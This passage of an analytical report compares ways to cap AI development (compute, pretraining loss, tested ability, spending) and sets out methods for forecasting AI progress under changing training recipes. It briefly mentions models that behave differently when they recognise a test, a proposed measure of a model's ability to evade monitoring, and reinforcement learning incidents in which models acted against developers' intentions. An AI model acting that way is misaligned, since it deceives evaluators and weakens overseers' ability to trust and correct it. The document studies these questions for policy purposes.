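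The same disclosure also affects proposed international agreements to slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure of under 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov answers that this depends on when dangerous abilities appear, and that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10²⁶. His starting figure is a guess. If it is right, another threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵ (our calculation).

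### Limits based on prediction loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Companies would agree on common limits and not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay on 30 November. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but they named no outside body to check compliance.

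Limits based on loss have an advantage over compute thresholds because they account for gains in training efficiency. If a new method makes pretraining four times as efficient, a developer can train a much better model while staying under a compute threshold, but will reach a loss limit with a quarter of the compute previously needed. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz makes this point and adds that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency rather than more compute. Ajeya Cotra also called loss a natural basis for limits.

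In his reply of 4 December, Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his reasons.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a loss limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

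Developers can also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a company mixes a model's predictions with 10% random guessing over a large vocabulary. The probability of nearly every correct token falls by a tenth, which adds about −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to be at about 0.86, although its top-ranked token at each position would not change (own arithmetic). An inspector with access to the model would notice this trick. It would be harder to object if the company trained on less text of the kind used in the test.

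Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This suggests that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but doesn't show that a model with less pretraining and more reinforcement learning is more dangerous than one with the opposite mix. Anthropic relies heavily on reinforcement learning, so it has experience of the problem and an interest in how the limits are set.

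These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. According to Kaplan, Pachocki's proposal would combine loss with other measurements, but loss is the only one OpenAI has published figures for.

If Ivanov's result for open models also held for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, from 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about 7 (own arithmetic). The effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov adds that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

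Raising a limit could also cause a sudden jump in ability. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods, which they could then apply all at once.

### Compute, loss, tested ability and spending compared

The next table shows what happens to each kind of limit when developers change how they train models. A limit "holds" if it still stops models at about the same level of ability.

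| Change | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Tested ability | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient pretraining | Abler models pass | Holds | Holds | Abler models pass |
| Overtraining | Stops weaker models | Holds | Holds | Stops weaker models |
| More reinforcement learning | Abler models pass, even if it counts | Abler models pass | Holds | Abler models pass |
| More compute per answer | Abler systems pass | Abler systems pass | Holds if tests allow as much compute as users have | Abler systems pass |
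| Distillation | Abler models pass | Partly holds | Holds | Abler models pass |

A limit on spending has the same weaknesses as one on compute, and it also weakens as chips get cheaper. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost of that ability falls about fourfold a year (own arithmetic: 3 × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 4.0). A limit based on company revenue wouldn't depend on training methods at all, but it would identify companies that can afford safety work rather than models that are dangerous.

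A limit based on tested ability is the least affected by changes in training methods, because it measures what the other limits are meant to predict. Its main drawback is that the tests come after most of the training. Results also depend on how much effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. A general score like the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show whether a model can help build a weapon, so a regulator would need separate tests for each danger and would have to replace them as models reached the maximum score.

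Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as one measure and adds three others: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside the companies to check the figures. OpenAI doesn't offer this in its essays. The measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI.

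California is considering rules that would depend less on compute. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. The recommendations are not law, and such a cap would require measuring how much AI contributes to the research. METR could estimate this only roughly, even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

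## Building a forecast that allows for changes of recipe

California's technology department has to reconsider the state's definition of a frontier model every year, so the law can be updated after a new training method appears. A forecaster has to allow for such a method in advance. One way is to list the quantities that depend on the current recipe, choose a target that keeps its meaning when the recipe changes, give growth rates as distributions that can shift over time, and include new recipes as random events.

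All four steps use the same example. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Reaching it takes 5.4 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from training compute alone, and 2.9 years if better methods raise that growth to 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, a single fourfold gain from a new recipe saves only about 0.6 years (ln 4 / ln 10.7, own arithmetic).

### Listing what depends on the recipe

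All three numbers in the example contain assumptions about how developers train and use models.

| Number | What it assumes | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's effective compute | Later training and answering time add as much ability as they do now | A better use of reinforcement learning or longer answers |
| 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute | Companies keep a steady share of their chips for large training runs | A shift of chips to customers or experiments |
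| 3.0-fold yearly gain from methods | Pretraining keeps improving at its past average rate, with compute still growing | An end to gains that depend on scale, or a new architecture |

Writing down the assumptions behind a forecast shows which parts of it a single change would affect. For example, if companies move chips from training models to answering questions, the compute available for training falls, but the training compute needed to reach a given ability may fall too, because longer answers add ability. A forecaster who changes only one of these estimates will get the date wrong.

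The list can contain only choices that people recognise as choices. In 2020 hardly anyone would have included the length of the warmup period, although it helped produce the wrong exponent in Kaplan's rule.

### Choosing a target that survives the change

Forecasts of parameter counts became useless when developers began training smaller models for longer, but a forecast of what models can do would still have been meaningful. In the example, the forecaster should therefore define the milestone as a task or a test result and treat the factor of 1,000 as an uncertain estimate of the distance to it. If a new recipe cuts that factor to 300, the date comes forward by about half a year at 10.7-fold growth a year (own arithmetic).

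The scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which the Epoch Capabilities Index is based, suits this purpose because it uses no information about compute or dates. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark from

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is larger for benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A new way of training can raise C, but it doesn't change what C means.

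A single score can still hide differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a company can raise its score by concentrating on some skills. Converting the score to a time horizon also magnifies errors. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend to October 2028 and converting the result gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

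Benchmark tasks may also be much easier than the work a forecaster cares about. Naam calculates that the time horizons in AI 2027, a detailed forecast from April 2025, are more than a hundred times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. A forecast should therefore name the test, the required success rate and the amount of compute allowed per answer.

### Rates that can change

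Anson Ho puts improvement in methods at between 2-fold and 50-fold a year. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the milestone is 3.5 years away if methods improve 2-fold a year and 1.9 years away if they improve 10-fold (own arithmetic).

The growth rate can also change along the way. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold in the first year, and then the rate halves, so that each further 10.7-fold increase takes two years. The milestone then takes 4.8 years instead of 2.9. If the rate doubles instead, the milestone takes 2.0 years (own arithmetic). Either change shifts the milestone date by more than a fourfold jump does.

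Drawing the rates for compute and methods independently can make the forecast's range too narrow. Much of the past gain from methods depended on larger training runs, so if growth in compute slows, progress in methods may slow too. The forecaster should make the two rates rise and fall together in at least some scenarios.

### New recipes as random events

A forecaster can allow for a new recipe without knowing what it will be, given rough estimates of how often recipes change and how much they save. Since 2020 there have been perhaps three large gains: Chinchilla's rule, reasoning models, and the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. If each is an independent random event, three in six and a half years is compatible with a rate between one every eight years and slightly more than one a year (own calculation, 90% interval). It is also unclear whether the third was a new recipe or a recovery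 from earlier trouble.

The main risk in this step is counting the same gain twice. The measured 3.0-fold yearly gain from methods already includes the gain from Chinchilla. One fourfold gain every three years averages 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59-fold a year. A forecaster who adds such gains as separate events should therefore lower the steady rate from 3.0 to 3.0 / 1.59 ≈ 1.89 (own arithmetic).

The steady rate falls further if architectures count as events too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule together account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that share applies to the yearly rate of 3.0, everything else contributed only a 3.0^0.12 ≈ 1.14-fold gain a year (own arithmetic). But most estimates of the yearly rate leave out gains from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster can add new ones in full.

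Multiplying the sizes of several gains can also overstate the total, as the MIT experiments showed.

### A small simulation of the milestone

The simulation starts with constant growth and adds one kind of uncertainty at a time:

- Fourfold gains arrive at random, once every three years on average. Steady growth is lower to compensate, so average growth stays the same.
- Methods improve 3.0-fold a year with a probability of one half, and twofold or tenfold with a probability of one quarter each.
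- After the first year, the steady growth rate stays as it was with a probability of one half, and halves or doubles with a probability of one quarter each.

Adding up the probabilities for every possible number of gains solves the model exactly. For instance, with only the first kind of uncertainty, the milestone takes 3.6 years if no gain arrives, which has a probability of e^(−3.6/3) ≈ 30%. The table gives the number of years until the chance of having reached the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% (own calculation).

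| Assumptions | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10.7-fold growth | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| With random fourfold gains | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Also an uncertain rate for methods | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Also a possible halving or doubling of the rate | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Counted from December 2026, the range in the last row runs from summer 2028 to summer 2031. The milestone also has about a 5% chance of taking longer than the 5.4 years it would take with growth in training compute alone. The median hardly changes from row to row, so anyone who reports only the median will see no benefit in the extra work. But counting past gains twice, by applying the fourfold gains on top of the full 10.7-fold growth, lowers the median in the second row to 2.3 years, which is almost seven months too early.

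The probabilities are judgements, and other forecasters should replace them with their own. The assumption that every gain is fourfold is the weakest, since it rules out both small improvements and another change as large as the Transformer.

### Whether a suspected break is real

When several models are above the trend line, the usual way to test whether the rate has changed is to fit two line segments and compare them with a single line. The best two-segment fit always matches the data at least as well, because a single line is the special case in which both segments have the same slope. The improvement is therefore evidence of a change only if it is larger than chance would produce.

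If the forecaster chooses a date, such as the release of o1-preview, before looking at the data, the economist Gregory Chow's standard 1960 test is enough to check whether the trend changed then. Searching the data for the date that best fits a change makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent dates and a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% (own arithmetic). Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

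Economists have developed tests for unknown break dates, which demand stronger evidence. With few models, a forecaster can get the same protection by simulation:

1. Fit a single line to the real scores, then find the best two-segment fit and record how much it reduces the squared errors.
2. Create thousands of artificial series from the single line, with the same release dates and the same amount of random scatter.
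3. Search each artificial series for its best break.
4. Count how often chance alone gives an improvement as large as the real one.

A quicker method is the Bayesian information criterion, which Epoch AI used in April 2026 to choose between one line and two. It penalises each extra parameter in a fit, so with 17 models, a break date and a second slope are worth adding only if they reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 28% (own arithmetic: 1 − e^(−2 ln 17 / 17)).

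A dataset often has fewer independent models than its total suggests. In METR's data on Anthropic, two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add little independent evidence. Companies have also begun to release models more often, which can make progress look faster when each record counts as one data point. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with a value for each day between releases. It also left out one model or one block of days at a time to see whether a different curve would fit best.

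Comparing several measures helps, although they may disagree on details. Epoch AI finds a 90% speed-up in April 2024 on its own index, but a 40% speed-up in October 2024 in METR's time horizons. Neither date is precise enough to identify the cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also acknowledges that a fit with one sharp break may be wrong if the rate rose gradually.

Splitting the data by developer, as nostalgebraist did, can reveal breaks in the trend that come only from a change of leader. For example, if one company leads by 5 points and gains 6 a year while another gains 14, the second takes the lead after about seven and a half months. The industry's record then starts to rise more than twice as fast, although neither company has changed its rate (own arithmetic). But splitting leaves even fewer models to study for each company, which makes a real change harder to confirm.

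### How much old data to keep

Discarding all the data from before a break can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Old data biases the estimate towards a rate that no longer holds, but it also reduces random error. Keeping some of it helps most when the break is small and there are few new observations.

Doubling the period covered cuts the standard error of a trend line's slope by a factor of about 2.8 if models come out at regular intervals (own arithmetic, 2^1.5). Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations for every number estimated, which means at least four to six models for a straight line.

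They also tested a method that avoids dating the break. It makes one forecast from each possible starting point and averages them. In 5,000 simulated series for each set of conditions, averaging was among the best methods when the break was small. When the break was large, estimating its date first worked better. With no break at all, averaging increased the mean squared error by two or three percent compared with using all the data. That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against a break, but the series had 100 to 200 observations and the forecasts went one step ahead. With 20 models and a forecast several years out, the loss could be larger.

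Time horizons provide a real test. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days for that year. Extending the historical rate to November 2026 gives 11 hours, extending the 2025 rate gives 26 hours, and averaging the two growth rates gives 17 hours (own arithmetic). METR then reported up to 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks. The forecast from recent data alone came closest, as one would expect after a large break, but nobody could be sure in August 2025 that the faster rate would last.

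The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry traced many of the worst forecast failures to shifts in the level of a series. One remedy they examined is to add the latest forecast error to all later forecasts. In the example, an unnoticed fourfold gain would leave the old trend line 0.6 years behind, and this correction would remove the error at once. It doesn't fix a wrong slope, so if errors keep appearing in the same direction after each correction, the rate of progress has probably changed. And if the latest model was unusually good or bad by chance, the correction carries that error into every later forecast.

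All these methods deal with breaks that have already happened. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the period they are forecasting, and note that if one could, the best forecast would have to consider the possible new rates. The random events and changing rates in the simulation are a crude way to do this.

### Combining models and deciding in advance what would count as evidence

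Pesaran and Timmermann note that a simple average of forecasts is usually hard to beat. Averaging works for next year's benchmark score, but not always for a date. If one model predicts 2028 on the assumption that AI speeds up research, and another predicts 2036 on the assumption that the present gains run out, the average is 2032, which neither model predicts. It is better to keep both possibilities and assign a probability to each.

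Agreement between models is good evidence only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined three methods of estimating when AI will automate coding: time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But each method only set the amount of effective compute required, and the rest of the model was the same for all three, so an error in the forecast growth of effective compute would affect all three dates.

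Giving percentiles with a forecast makes later surprises easier to judge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra gives her 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026 a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR's November figure falls well inside that range. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that had made her forecast look too low had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence about the exact level.

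A forecaster can also work out beforehand how far a result should move the forecast. In the simulation, the chance that growth doubles is 25%. Suppose estimates of effective compute are typically off by a factor of two, and the estimate for some half-year after the first year shows a sevenfold gain instead of the 3.3-fold gain expected at the old rate. The chance that growth has doubled then rises to 40%, which is not enough to abandon the old rate. A second such half-year would raise it to 53% (both figures are own calculations that leave out the random jumps).

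Forecasters also need to choose the measure in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have called the scenario either too fast or too slow.

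### Backtests from 2020, 2022 and 2024

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the information available at an earlier date. A backtest for 2020 uses the same thousandfold increase in effective compute, starting from GPT-3. Effective compute had grown that much by spring 2023, two and a half years sooner than it would have at the growth rate Cotra expected.

Using all the evidence she had wouldn't have been enough to correct this error. Astral Codex Ten recounts that she knew of a 16-month halving time for image classifiers, a 13-month one for a type of optimisation software, and a colleague's reading of an older study that suggested 13 to 36 months. These correspond to yearly gains of 1.3 to 1.9 times. With the growth in training compute that she expected, the thousandfold distance takes 4.2 to 5.5 years. If we add the random gains and allow the rate to halve or double, the chance of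 getting there in 2.9 years or less is 11% (own calculation, using the simulation's weights for yearly gains of 1.26, 1.7 and 1.9), so the true date would have been barely inside the 80% range. Allowing the rate to change provides nearly all the protection against this error, because every measurement available in 2020 was too low.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that good text would run out in mid-2024. They listed better filtering as a possibility, and a tenfold increase in the stock of text from it would have added 4.4 years. The thirtyfold increase in the later estimate adds 6.5 years (own arithmetic, assuming data use doubles every 16 months). A forecaster could have included a possible tenfold increase without knowing which filtering method would work, and the range would have extended to late 2028 instead of ending in 2025.

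By June 2026, 21 months after the first reasoning models, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 18 points higher than it would have been under the old trend of 6 points a year. Doubling that rate accounts for 10.5 of those points. A gain equivalent to four times the compute adds about 5 more, based on the 8 points per tenfold increase in compute from Meta's Llama 3.1 models (own arithmetic). Together these make about 15.5 points, so the procedure would have included an outcome close to the real one, though not as the most likely outcome.

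These tests make the procedure look better than it is, because the simulation's probabilities were chosen after the 2024 break. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves has a milder form of the same problem, because the winning curve separates reasoning models from others, a distinction nobody would have drawn in early 2024. The fairest test is still a forecast published with its probabilities before the event.

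### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project publishes such forecasts every few months. The first stage of its model estimates when an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, will arrive. The December 2025 version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. In the model, methods improve smoothly, at a rate that depends on research effort and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

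The model has no separate term for a new training recipe. The range for the current doubling time covers part of the uncertainty, and the forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. At the time, Kokotajlo considered giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope, which is similar to the random events in the simulation above. He also thought the faster trend since 2024 was probably temporary.

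According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. The three forecasters used the same model but still disagreed, most of all about late dates, with 90th percentiles of 2030, 2050 and 2070.

The August update also has a simpler method that shows which assumptions matter most. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Halving the required gain would save one doubling, or 5 months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months, which he derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, would save 6 months (own arithmetic).

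METR's report on Anthropic then provided a hard test of the full model. Lifland and colleagues derived from the report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median arrival date for AI that can replace a company's human researchers is February 2027, while most of their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

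Filtering in this way uses the new evidence consistently, but it can only select among explanations that the model contains. No simulated future includes acceleration from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late or from a one-time increase in model size. If either caused part of Anthropic's acceleration, the filter will instead select futures in which AI is unusually good at research, and those futures have early dates as a result. The forecasters had a reason for their choice, since METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. They also looked for faults in the model itself but reached no firm conclusion.

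Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly based on this one report. He considers growth in experimental compute a likely cause of the acceleration. He adds that the report covers only AI research, so it can't show whether progress would carry over to fields where data is harder to collect. Forecasters could use a version of the model with random recipe changes to assign probabilities to these explanations before the next scores arrive.

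### Changes that nobody can anticipate

Yudkowsky's objection to Biological Anchors also applies to this procedure. A truly new way of building AI may not resemble earlier changes, so their frequency and size would be a poor guide to it. Some past changes were already far outside the simulation's assumptions. The MIT study estimates that the Transformer, even when trained by Kaplan's rule, was worth a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. Another gain of that size would bring the milestone 2.5 years closer, cutting the wait from 2.9 years to about five months (own arithmetic).

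A critic of the AI 2027 forecasts who writes as titotal recommends "plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty". In their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters reply that they never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone. Both are partly right. A plan that works only if AI arrives in one year is a bad one, but planners still have to decide which years to cover.

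Unknown changes are also no reason to assume a late date. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who find a flaw in a forecast and conclude that nothing unusual will happen soon, when the flaw could just as well mean that the danger is closer. The errors in Biological Anchors did mean that the danger was closer than forecast. A forecaster can leave some probability outside the model, as Cotra did with the tenth that none of her anchors covered, and should spread it over early dates as well as late ones.
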